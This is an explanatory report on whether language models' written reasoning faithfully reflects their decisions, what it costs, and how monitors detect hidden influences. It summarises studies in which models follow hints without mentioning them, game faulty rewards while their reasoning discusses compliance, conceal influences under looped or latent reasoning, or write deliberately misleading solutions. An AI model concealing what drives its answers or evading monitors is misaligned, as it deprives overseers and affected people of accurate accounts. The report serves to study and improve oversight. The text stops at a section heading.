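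The researchers collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair of opposite questions as unfaithful if the model did much better on one than on the other, and if the errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of comparison. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. For DeepSeek R1, it was 0.37%.

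*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls this kind of failure post-hoc reasoning, in which a model constructs steps to justify an answer it has already settled on. It distinguishes this from spurious chains, whose steps look coherent but have no real causal connection to the question or the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues found some signs that the models leaned toward an answer before the reasoning began, but they accept that a change of wording might simply lead a model to recall different facts.

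The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but the test detects only hidden influences that lead to contradictions. If a model marked every letter with a certain heading as routine, its answers would be consistent and the test would miss the heading's influence.

### Medical exam questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The models had to write up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

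Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the stated steps often did not produce the answers. But they removed evidence from the question, not steps from the reasoning. A patient description can contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a doctor might also reach that diagnosis with any one of them removed.

They also report that deletions helped at a higher rate than they harmed, although accuracy fell slightly for all three models. Both can be true because the help rate is a share of the wrong answers and the harm rate is a share of the right ones. ChatGPT-5 had given 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones, so correcting a few of the wrong ones produced a high help rate. For Claude and Gemini, the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

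Their hint experiment is more troubling. When they added a line that named a wrong option as the correct answer, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but still followed it in 80%. The heading "Routine referral" is a similar hint, because it states the answer before the model has read the facts.

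The researchers also tried a subtler influence, giving the models worked examples in which the right answer was always option B, but this had almost no effect on the models' answers. Barez and colleagues describe older experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which a similar pattern reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned it. The newer models may be more robust, or the medical questions may have been easier.

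The steps in the medical study were part of the requested reply, so the results apply to explanations that a doctor or patient might see, but not necessarily to the raw reasoning that companies withhold.

### Job and loan applications

A bank or employer has more reason to worry about an applicant's name or religion than about an inserted answer. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, report that Karvonen and Marks had already found racial and gender differences of 6% to 12% in models' hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks had chosen in advance which characteristics to test. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search:

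1. A language model reads a small sample of applications and suggests characteristics that might affect the decision.
2. It writes two versions of each application that differ in one characteristic.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and explains its decisions.
4. Another model checks whether the explanations cite the characteristic as a reason.
5. A statistical test compares how often the decision flips in each direction.

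If a characteristic had no effect, decisions would flip by chance about equally often in both directions. The researchers call an effect unmentioned if the explanations cite the characteristic in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

Researchers tested seven models on hiring, lending and university admissions. In one test with 2,500 invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 93 more times, when a sentence identified them with a minority religion instead of a majority one. Among the pairs where changing the religion changed the decision, the explanations cited religion in only 12.4%. In one pair, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other, although the finances were identical.

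In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women without mentioning it, and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points. Two models also favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. To test their method, the researchers gave a model 40 hidden instructions to favour or disfavour certain characteristics, and the method detected 34 of them.

Some of these effects may be fair, and some may not be real. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect on decisions, and some characteristics may be legitimate criteria. The rewritten applications may also differ in unintended ways. For about a third of the reported effects, the 95% confidence interval includes zero. Still, the pattern for gender and race recurred across tasks and companies.

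Someone who reads only the explanations would miss most of this. A refused applicant would see a sensible sentence about debt, with no sign that the same debt was acceptable in another version of her file. The bank can find the effect only by comparing many pairs. A single pair is weak evidence, because a model may give different answers to the same application on different runs.

Models also differ in what they disclose. GPT-4.1 cited one characteristic related to race in 6% of its initial responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast cited it in 67.5%. A reviewer could spot a possible problem by reading Grok's explanations but would probably miss it in GPT-4.1's. However, Grok sometimes mentioned a characteristic only to dismiss it, and a dismissal does not show that the characteristic had no effect.

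### Faithfulness and monitorability

An explanation can be useful to a monitor without being fully faithful. If the referral system's reasoning mentions the heading for only some of the affected letters, a monitor that flags those letters could still reveal the fault. But a faithful explanation may be too hard for the monitor to judge. Monitorability, unlike faithfulness, depends on who or what reads the text and what they are looking for.

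Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with two experiments. In their work on security flaws, they gave three OpenAI models the code, the DeepSeek model's reasoning and answer, and a correct reference answer. The three models voted on whether the analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. Their vote matched the human label in 42% of cases, whereas labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched it in 53%. In one case, all three accepted a claim that certain characters would make a program write past the end of its memory. A human expert with the same information rejected the claim because the functions involved all stop at the first such character.

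The monitor therefore failed because it lacked the competence to use the information it had. The experiment shows that a monitor's failure does not prove the explanation was unfaithful. It does not fully demonstrate a faithful explanation that nobody could monitor, because the test on activations gave only partial evidence of faithfulness.

The other experiment used questions that included a false claim that an expert had endorsed a wrong answer. A monitor correctly identified whether the claim had changed the model's answer in all 22 test cases. But a simple rule based only on the final answer also got all 22 right, so the monitor's success is not evidence about the reasoning. Li and colleagues also tried seven ways of locating the claim's effect inside the model, but none isolated it. The effect may be spread across the model, or the methods may be too weak to find it.

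They propose that anyone who makes a claim about a chain of thought should state which links they have tested, from the model to its text, from the text to the answer, and from the text and answer to the monitor's verdict. For the hospital, this would mean separate evidence for separate claims:

| Claim | Evidence the hospital would need | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can read the reasoning | Access to the text for every letter | Whether the text is accurate or complete |
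| The mark depends on the written steps | Tests that edit the steps and let the model finish | Whether the heading influenced the steps |
| The reasoning discloses the heading's influence | Paired letters with and without the heading | Whether it discloses other influences |
| A checker finds wrong marks | Letters with known correct marks, and a comparison with a checker that sees only the mark | Whether the written steps produced the mark |

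OpenAI found that monitors do better with the reasoning than without it. This is evidence for the last claim and supports using monitors, but a vendor should not cite it as proof that the reasoning explains each decision.

### Rates for older and newer models

The share of explanations that mention a hint varies too much to summarize in a single figure, even for one model. Barez and colleagues cite two other studies that tested DeepSeek R1, one by Yanda Chen and colleagues and one by Chua and Evans. The table lists their results with those of the experiments above.

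| Study | Model | Explanations that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Yanda Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 25% |
| Yanda Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 | about 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek V3, which does not reason at length by default | 7% |
| Richards and colleagues | Six small open models | 0–10% |
| Afolabi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1, with wrong hints | 51% |
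| Afolabi and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | almost none |
| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek 14B, with an expert's supposed opinion | 73% |

The studies used different hints, selected different cases and had different rules for what counts as a mention. A vendor could therefore get a reassuring figure by choosing a hint that models tend to mention.

None of these experiments tested GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5, which Li and colleagues name among the more capable models released since they submitted their paper. Newer models might disclose more, as DeepSeek R1 did compared with V3, but greater ability does not guarantee this, since ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not mention medical hints.

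A hospital that buys a newer model can check, on its own letters, whether the model's explanations mention what affected the answer. When it tests the effect of headings, as suggested earlier, it could also count how often the explanation mentions the heading in cases where the mark changes. It could repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

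## What showing the steps costs in accuracy, time and money

A hospital that already uses a language model can often make it write out its steps by changing the instructions. The effect on accuracy depends on the task. Written reasoning helps a great deal with mathematics, does little for many other tasks and slightly lowers most models' scores on clinical text. It also uses more computing, and reading it takes staff time.

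### Mathematics and everything else

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers to find out where chain of thought helps. Each compared a model answering directly with the same model writing out its reasoning first. Writing out the reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

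The researchers' own tests of 14 models showed the same pattern. On MMLU, an exam that covers many subjects, up to 95% of the improvement came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

They also had models write a plan for each problem as a short program or a set of logical formulas. They then compared having the model answer at once, having it work through the plan in text, and having ordinary software run the plan. Working through the plan in text usually beat answering at once, but the software did better still in most settings. Written steps therefore seem to help mainly with carrying out calculations, which software does more reliably and can log. This is another reason for the hospital to use code to compare five weeks with three.

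Many newer models have a reasoning mode that customers can switch on or off. *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) compared six models in both modes on 100 hard multiple-choice questions for actuaries, who calculate insurance and pension risks. Reasoning mode raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 85% to 98%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by 2 points. Most of the others gained one to four points, which could be chance in a test of 100 questions.

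Other recent comparisons are just as mixed. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports on 12 models that answer questions about images. Reasoning mode raised scores by about 14 points on two tasks but lowered them by 8.9 points on estimating volume and 7.4 on counting visible floors. The average gain was 0.9 points, though the default limit of 1,024 tokens may have cut some of the reasoning short. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), reasoning mode was better at recognizing fine-grained emotions in 12 of 14 comparisons but worse at simpler sentiment judgements in 36% to 57% of cases. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models did better on one test of inferring what people think and worse on another.

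The referral decision requires careful reading and three easy comparisons, so these results give little reason to expect a large gain from written reasoning.

### Clinical text

The closest evidence for the hospital is *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. The tasks included diagnosing diseases, extracting facts and summarising notes, using health records, case reports and online consultations. Each model did every task twice, once giving only the answer and once reasoning step by step before answering.

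Of the 95 models, 82 (86.3%) scored lower when they showed the steps. The strongest models, which scored about 44 out of 100, had modest losses of 1.6 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash), 2.1 (DeepSeek R1) and 3.5 (GPT-4o). Weaker models generally lost more. Thirteen models improved, ten of them by less than a point.

Wu and colleagues give two main explanations for why models scored lower when they reasoned before answering. One is that errors accumulate in long chains of reasoning. The longer a model's reasoning, the further its score fell below its score for direct answers to the same questions. The other is that the reasoning strays from the information about the patient. Scores fell less when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the source text. Numbers, units and abbreviations for laboratory tests were more common in chains that led to wrong answers.

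The researchers also had another model check the reasoning on three difficult tasks. It found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's reasoning chains and in 23% to 28% of those from three other models. A clinical expert who reviewed a sample noticed that models sometimes treated a past condition as a current one, as the referral system does with the hoarse patient's cold.

These explanations rest on correlations, and part of the decline may have simpler causes. For one analysis, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time when asked for steps, which implies that some models often failed to give a usable answer. Many of the tasks also involved extracting or summarising text, where step-by-step reasoning helps less.

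When asked only for an answer, all six Qwen3 models tested in both reasoning and non-reasoning modes scored higher in reasoning mode, by about 2 to 6 points. Asking the same models to write steps in their replies while in reasoning mode lowered their scores. If a hospital's model already reasons before it answers and the vendor reveals that reasoning, reading it does not reduce accuracy, but asking for a second set of steps in the reply might.

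### Stating the result before the reasons

Lawyers and military officers often state a conclusion first and then defend it. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, propose that AI systems in high-stakes domains do the same. Their prompt asks for four labelled sections:

1. an answer preview, yes or no
2. two or three key facts from the text supplied
3. an analysis of how each fact supports the answer, in the profession's own terms
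4. a conclusion that summarises the evidence and ends with "My answer is" and yes or no

They tested four open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on 1,618 yes-or-no questions. The questions were about the tone of financial news (128), unfair terms in consumer contracts (396), the American rule on hearsay evidence (94) and the findings of medical research (1,000). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models.

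| Method | Financial news | Contracts | Hearsay | Medical research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 94.3 | 93.9 | 49.5 | 86.1 | 80.9 |
| Chain of thought | 92.7 | 91.5 | 49.7 | 80.5 | 78.6 |
| Several lines of reasoning, then choosing the best | 93.6 | 89.8 | 45.0 | 82.4 | 77.7 |
| Answer, then questions to check it | 88.9 | 90.2 | 54.5 | 83.9 | 79.4 |
| Retrieval of relevant passages | 95.3 | 86.6 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 76.9 |
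| Retrieval with self-criticism | 76.5 | 88.0 | 48.1 | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Result, then justification | 95.5 | 96.1 | 54.5 | 89.5 | 83.9 |

On average, chain of thought was 2.3 points less accurate than direct answers, and the new format, which states the result first, was 3 points more accurate. These averages give the 94 hearsay questions as much weight as the 1,000 medical ones. Weighting every question equally gives the same ranking, with 86.5% for direct answers, 82.4% for chain of thought and 89.6% for the new format. On hearsay, even the best methods did little better than random guessing.

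Some of the advantage may come from clearer formatting. When Qian and colleagues removed all the instructions about presentation, average accuracy fell to 51.0%, and on financial news it fell to 35.1%. Many replies probably contained no clear yes or no for the scoring software to find, since models that had scored over 90% on these questions are unlikely to have become worse than chance at answering them. The paper's chain-of-thought prompt doesn't specify a form for the final answer either, so it may have had the same problem. Removing the instructions about facts, evidence and terminology lowered accuracy by only 4.3 points.

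Qian and colleagues also scored the outputs on six measures of structure and grounding, all of which correlated with correct answers (r = 0.20 to 0.42). The three they group under "faithfulness" count professional terms, phrases such as "based on", and specific details such as numbers. An invented justification could contain all of these, so the measures do not test whether the text reflects what produced the answer. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a response can score well despite factual errors, and that a structured justification may make a wrong answer more convincing.

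### Whether a later justification is an audit

A justification that follows the answer cannot have helped to produce it. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, set this out formally. If x is the letter, δ the instruction to answer first and then justify, y the answer and c the justification, the model generates them in this order:

y ~ LM(· | x, δ)

c ~ LM(· | x, δ, y)

The answer depends on the letter and the instruction, while the justification also depends on the answer. Software can therefore stop the model before it writes the justification without changing the answer.

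Asking a model to justify its answer can nevertheless improve the answer. In tests of 13 models on nine sets of questions, it beat direct answering in 99 of the 117 combinations. Qwen3.5 27B's score on graduate-level science questions rose from 49.9% to 62.7%. Sin and colleagues suggest that the model prepares for the justification while it computes the answer. They report an average relative improvement of 15.57%, but this measure makes some small gains look large, since a rise from 1.44% to 2.88% on competition mathematics counts as a 100% improvement.

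The format that Qian and colleagues propose is harder to classify because it requires the answer at both the beginning and the end. They do not state which answer they scored. If they scored the last one, the facts and analysis before it could have influenced it. One of their four models, a smaller relative of DeepSeek R1, was also designed to reason before replying.

A later justification lets the nurse check whether the quoted facts are in the letter and whether they meet the guideline, but it does not let her audit the process that led to the mark. A judge who finds while writing that the reasons do not hold up can change the ruling, whereas a model that has already answered "routine" may simply produce reasons for that answer. Such a justification would not by itself satisfy the European requirement to explain to the patient the procedure actually applied.

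The hospital could also have code apply the guideline to the listed facts, as suggested earlier. That could catch answers that contradict their own reasons, but it would miss the mistake about the hoarse patient's cold, because the model's answer follows from that mistake.

### Tokens, delay, storage and reading

Vendors usually charge by the token, so longer reasoning costs more. It also delays the answer, because the model has to write the reasoning first. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports how much longer three models took in reasoning mode to predict individual people's survey answers. The table compares these delays with the extra charges that Schmidt measured.

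| Test | Model | Cost of reasoning mode | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarial questions | Average of six models | about 2.5 times the price | about +3.5 points |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4.7 times the price | +13 points |
| Survey predictions | Qwen 3 | 21 times as long | 2 points or less |
| | Gemma 4 | 5 times as long | 2 points or less |
| | Ministral 3 | 3 times as long | +1.6 points |

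The delays are partly due to a higher limit on output length in reasoning mode, and they would differ on other hardware. The survey predictions also correlated more closely with people's real answers, an improvement that accuracy does not measure.

The choice of model can affect cost more than the choice of mode. Four models tied for the best score in Schmidt's multiple-choice test, at 98%, but their costs for all 100 answers ranged from about 9 cents to more than $1.50. At those prices, a hospital with 50,000 letters a year (an invented number) would pay between about $45 and $750 a year. Letters are longer than exam questions, so the actual cost would be higher, but probably still small for a hospital.

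*SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that on tasks such as checking whether a word is a palindrome, the gains in accuracy from extra reasoning did not always make up for the added tokens and delay, and that one model did better with reasoning switched off.

Published measurements of the cost of storing reasoning, or of having staff read it, are hard to find, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of the storage cost. A 3,000-word chain of thought takes up about 18 kilobytes as plain text, so 50,000 of them would fit in less than one gigabyte, which costs almost nothing to store. Controlling access to the text, deleting it on time and finding the right record for a complaint would cost more.

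Reading is likely to be the largest expense. At the reading speed assumed earlier, a nurse would take about 32 seconds longer to read an explanation as long as GPT-4's in the radiology experiment than to read a diagnosis alone. For 50,000 letters a year, that adds up to about 440 hours, or about a quarter of a full-time job. At 3,000 words a letter, the reading would take more than 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time jobs.

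The answers with the longest reasoning may also be the least reliable. *When to Think and When to Look* (2025) reports that reasoning mode added the most tokens on harder questions and on those the model got wrong.

### What finance professionals said

The 20 finance professionals interviewed for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) did not describe a simple exchange of accuracy for explanation. They included bank managers, developers and AI vendors. Each was asked to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed, and to explain the order. The rankings were used to prompt discussion and were not analysed statistically.

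The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system must meet before anything else matters. One, who certifies AI systems, said that a financial firm would not get approval for a system without explainability. Two project managers at one bank said that European supervisors do not allow black boxes such as neural networks in decision-making. Evite and colleagues could not verify such accounts independently. But a bank that reads the rules this way will reject an opaque model from the start, however accurate it is.

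Whether people used a system depended on how easily they could understand it. A developer at another bank showed colleagues SHAP plots for a credit model and found that "the business would not understand it", so he had to translate the plots into plain descriptions. The model, a black box used in Asia, drew on unusual data such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app. He said it had helped the bank expand its credit card base by 40%, so giving it up could have meant losing a good deal of business. Other interviewees were willing to use a somewhat less accurate model if they could explain it.

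Most interviewees ranked speed and cost lower, but either could still stop a project. One project manager could leave a system in development running overnight, but another said nobody in customer service would use a tool that took an hour. One developer called counterfactual explanations "a very expensive search if it's a big model". That applies when a bank has to search for the change that would reverse a decision. If the hospital already suspects that something specific, such as the heading on a referral letter, affects the model's answers, it needs only one more run per letter to test this, or a few if the answers vary.

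The sample was small and mostly European, and the researchers recruited it partly through their own contacts. The interviewees may also have left out abandoned projects. The study shows how these professionals think about the trade-off, but it did not measure how much explanations reduced accuracy or raised costs.

### How many more errors reviewers must catch

Even if visible steps make a system less accurate, they can reduce the number of errors that reach patients if they help reviewers catch enough of them. In an invented example, an opaque system is wrong in 8% of cases and reviewers catch 20% of its errors, so the final error rate is 0.08 × 0.80 = 6.4%. If an auditable system is wrong in 10% of cases, reviewers would have to catch more than 36% of its errors to bring the final rate below 6.4%, since 0.10 × (1 − 0.36) = 6.4%.

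In general, let e be a system's error rate and c the share of its errors that reviewers catch, with A for the auditable system and O for the opaque one. The auditable system does better if

e_A(1 − c_A) < e_O(1 − c_O)

which is the same as

c_A > 1 − (e_O / e_A)(1 − c_O)

With the opaque system fixed at 8% errors, of which reviewers catch 20%, the requirement rises quickly as the auditable system gets worse:

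| Error rate of the auditable system | Share of errors that reviewers must catch |
|---|---|
| 8% | more than 20% |
| 9% | more than 29% |
| 10% | more than 36% |
| 12% | more than 47% |
| 16% | more than 60% |

The experiments with reviewers described earlier leave open whether such an improvement is realistic. In the experiment with law school admission questions, explanations raised the share of wrong answers that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. With that improvement, an auditable system could make up to 38% more errors than an opaque one and still leave fewer uncorrected. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, seeing the full reasoning did not help people reject more wrong answers, so any extra errors by the auditable system would leave more uncorrected.

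The inequality ignores correct outputs that reviewers wrongly overrule. If reviewers wrongly overrule a share w of correct outputs, the final error rate becomes e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w. Suppose they wrongly change 1% of the opaque system's correct marks and 2% of the auditable system's, because the reasoning gives them more to dispute. They would then have to catch about 45% of the auditable system's errors instead of 36%. If the percentages were reversed, because good reasons reassure reviewers, catching about 27% would be enough.

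The calculation also counts a missed cancer and a needless urgent appointment as one error each, and leaves out reviewers' time. A hospital could weight each kind of error by the harm it does and compare the systems when each is given the same number of staff hours.

Finally, the formula treats the error rates as fixed, although a record of the steps can help the hospital find and repair a recurring fault. If repairs cut the auditable system's error rate from 10% to 8%, reviewers would only have to catch a larger share of its errors than the 20% they catch with the opaque system.

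## What readable reasoning costs in training and model design

Training and design choices can make a model's reasoning unreadable long before a hospital buys the model. Training that rewards only correct answers does not reward readable text, and some new designs let a model compute more before it writes anything. In small experiments, keeping the text easy to check has reduced accuracy somewhat. It is unclear how much accuracy would fall in the largest models. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors.

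Rewarding only the answer also has the advantage that training does not penalise a model's admissions, so they can survive in the text, as Korbak and colleagues pointed out. But training does not protect them, because a shorter, stranger or emptier text earns the same reward if it leads to the same correct answers.

### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a GPT-4-family language model on primary-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions became largely unintelligible. Paid reviewers had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. They were reliable with solutions from the model before this training, but made more mistakes and took longer with later ones, most of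 all on problems that the model often got wrong.

To keep the solutions checkable, Kirchner and colleagues designed a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. Each round works as follows:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives a problem and a role, either "helpful" or "sneaky".
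3. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
4. The new solutions join the examples for training the next verifier.

The game is meant to produce two properties, which real models can only approximate. Let π(x) be the helpful prover's solution to problem x, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for a solution z. Completeness means that π(x) is always correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1. Soundness means that v(x, z) = 0 for every incorrect solution z that a prover of the same kind could write.

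The small verifier stands in for a hurried person, and training with it helped human reviewers too. Over several rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, until these were as easy to check as the original model's. The prover became much more accurate than the original model but remained less accurate than the version trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

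The game worked when the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by the computing used to train them. Training became unstable with a verifier a tenth of that size, while a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to follow.

These models are several generations old, so the tax may be different today. The method also needs problems with known answers, and a hospital has these only for letters about patients whose diagnosis later became clear. The game rewards solutions that people can check, even if those solutions don't reflect how the model found the answer. Kirchner and colleagues mention that a model could reason in one text and prove its answer in another. This might avoid the tax, but the readable text would then be a justification of the kind discussed in the previous section.

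### Text that teaches well and reads badly

Developers also train small models to imitate reasoning text written by a larger model. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared four kinds of text for this training. They trained four small models on questions about which events happened at the same time, and had 25 people rate each kind on a five-point scale.

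| Teaching text | Accuracy of the trained models | "I could follow each step" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1's own reasoning | Highest for three of four models | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summaries of that reasoning | Lower | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanations written afterwards | Lower | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Correct steps generated by a program | Among the lowest | 4.84 | 2.31 |

Models usually performed best when trained on the reasoning text that people found hardest to follow, and training on the clearest text produced some of the worst results. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use reasoning text to improve performance and generate separate explanations for users.

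The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The summaries were limited to under 100 words, so they may have taught less because they left out detail rather than because they were readable. The participants also rated "faithfulness" by whether the reasoning agreed with the facts supplied, which does not show whether that reasoning produced the answer.

### Rewards that contradict the instructions

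Readable text can also stop being informative. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied what happens when developers reward the wrong behaviour by mistake. They trained three open models on three tasks. For each task, one copy of the model received a reward that matched the instructions, and another received a faulty one:

- The model had to answer within a word limit, but the faulty reward favoured answers that exceeded it.
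- The model had to compare two responses that people had rated equally good, but the faulty reward favoured the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude.
- The model had to write a program that passed every test, but the faulty reward favoured programs that passed only some.

With the faulty rewards, the models broke the instructions in 87% of their outputs on average, compared with 5% for the other copies. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of these violations. Some answers were three times the permitted length, even though the reasoning before them was mostly about staying within the limit.

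To score the monitor, Yan and Hewitt used the measure from *Monitoring Monitorability*, the OpenAI paper of December 2025 described earlier, in a version for experiments that change something and watch for an effect. This version allows for outcomes that would have happened anyway. If P₁ is the rate of the outcome with the change and P₀ the rate without it, the change accounts for at least this share of the outcomes:

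R = (P₁ − P₀) / P₁

The monitor has to flag only that share to get full marks. The score is

min(1, F / R) × √(C₁ × C₀)

where F is the share of outcomes flagged when the change is present, C₁ is the share of other cases cleared when it is present, and C₀ is the share of cases cleared when it is absent.

In an invented example, the hospital's system marks 60% of letters routine with the heading and 20% without it, so R is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. If a monitor attributes half of the routine marks on letters with the heading to the heading, the first factor is 0.5 / 0.67, or 0.75. If it also clears 90% of the other letters in both groups, the score is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. In Yan and Hewitt's experiment, where the change was the faulty reward, the average score was 0.13, and no combination of model and task scored above 0.31.

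A vendor could create the same problem by training the referral system to reproduce old decisions in which staff followed the heading. The model might then also follow the heading but write only about the guideline.

Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to tell the model what its reward actually favours. A second language model compares outputs that earned high and low rewards and proposes a description of the reward. The researchers keep the description that most helps an untrained model earn the reward, and add it to the instructions during training. This raised monitorability scores by an average of 0.24 or 0.42, depending on the measure. One model then wrote that it needed to produce a "buggy solution". The developer still has to correct the reward after the method exposes the fault.

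Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, also found that reasoning can become uninformative when training does not act on the text directly. Rewarding a model for clean-looking reasoning can make the text less informative too. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues more hopefully that training on answers that software can verify may make a model's reasoning easier to monitor without further effort. The effect will vary, depending largely on whether the reward matches what the developer wants.

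### Shorter reasoning

Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so a developer may penalise a model for each token it writes. This probably leaves a monitor with less evidence to read. OpenAI's results support this indirectly, because monitors generally did better when its models wrote more. However, OpenAI compared models at different reasoning lengths rather than testing the effect of training with a penalty.

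*Monitoring Monitorability* found a possible way to regain some monitorability. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and its behaviour is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing in total. A hospital might accept that for the referral letters, where computing costs little, but a bank that has to answer customers within seconds might not.

### Latent reasoning

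A model with latent reasoning feeds the numbers from its last layer straight back in as input, instead of turning each intermediate result into a token and reading it back. A few such steps can replace a long passage of text.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares written reasoning with two methods of latent reasoning in a small Llama model with one billion parameters. In CODI, the model learns to reach the same internal state just before the answer as it would after writing the steps. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that learns to translate each latent step into text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

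| Method | School maths | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 25.5 | 68.3 |
| Written steps | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| Latent steps (CODI) | 55.5 | 66.4 |
| Latent steps (SIM-CoT) | 56.1 | 64.4 |

On maths problems, latent reasoning steps kept most of the benefit of written ones. On common-sense questions, answering immediately worked best, which fits the finding by Sprague and colleagues that written reasoning helps mainly with calculation.

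To test monitoring, Ferreira and colleagues added a hint to some questions that gave the correct answer as the user's opinion, and trained the models further to rely on it. Monitors then had to detect when the hint had changed an answer. The most consistent monitor was a probe, a small classifier run on the model's activations while the model writes its answer. The probe worked for both written and latent reasoning, so the activations still contained evidence of the hint's influence.

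Monitors that read written steps did as well as the probe in maths, where the steps sometimes failed to lead to the answer given. They did worse on common-sense questions, because many different arguments can support the same answer. Translating latent steps into text helped a specially trained monitor in maths but not on common-sense questions. On unfamiliar questions, performance mostly held up in maths but fell on common-sense questions. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model mattered more than whether the reasoning was written or latent.

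This is reassuring for a developer, who can access the model's internals and train a probe on labelled examples of the fault. It is much less reassuring for a hospital that rents the model. Even with that access, the hospital would have to suspect the heading before it could train a probe to look for it, and the patient could not dispute a probe's score the way she could dispute a sentence about her cold.

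### Looped models

A looped model still writes text, but it runs some or all of its layers several times before each token. This deepens the computation without adding parameters. If a model has L₁ layers that run once and L₂ layers that run T times, its effective depth is L₁ + T × L₂. Ouro-2.6B, an open model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and runs them all four times, for an effective depth of 192.

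More loops postpone the point at which, on Korbak and colleagues' argument, a model has to pass its results through the text. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether this makes models harder to monitor. They gave two Ouro models the correct answer as a user's guess and, in one set of tests, told them not to mention what had determined their answers. The score compares how often the reasoning acknowledged using the guess with how often the guess must have made the difference. On three of the eight tasks, it fell as the number of loops rose. These are the results for the smaller model:

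| Task | Four loops (default) | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The scores for reasoning on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. Neither changes in the models' success rates nor the length of the text explained the declines. In some examples with more loops, the model either left out the guess or used it as a separate check on its answer.

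Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor. That comparison is less exact because the models also differed in their training. The main experiment used one family of small models, and the clear declines in monitorability occurred when the researchers told the models to conceal something. More loops can therefore make a model harder to monitor on some tasks, but a looped design alone does not show that a model is hard to monitor.

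### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

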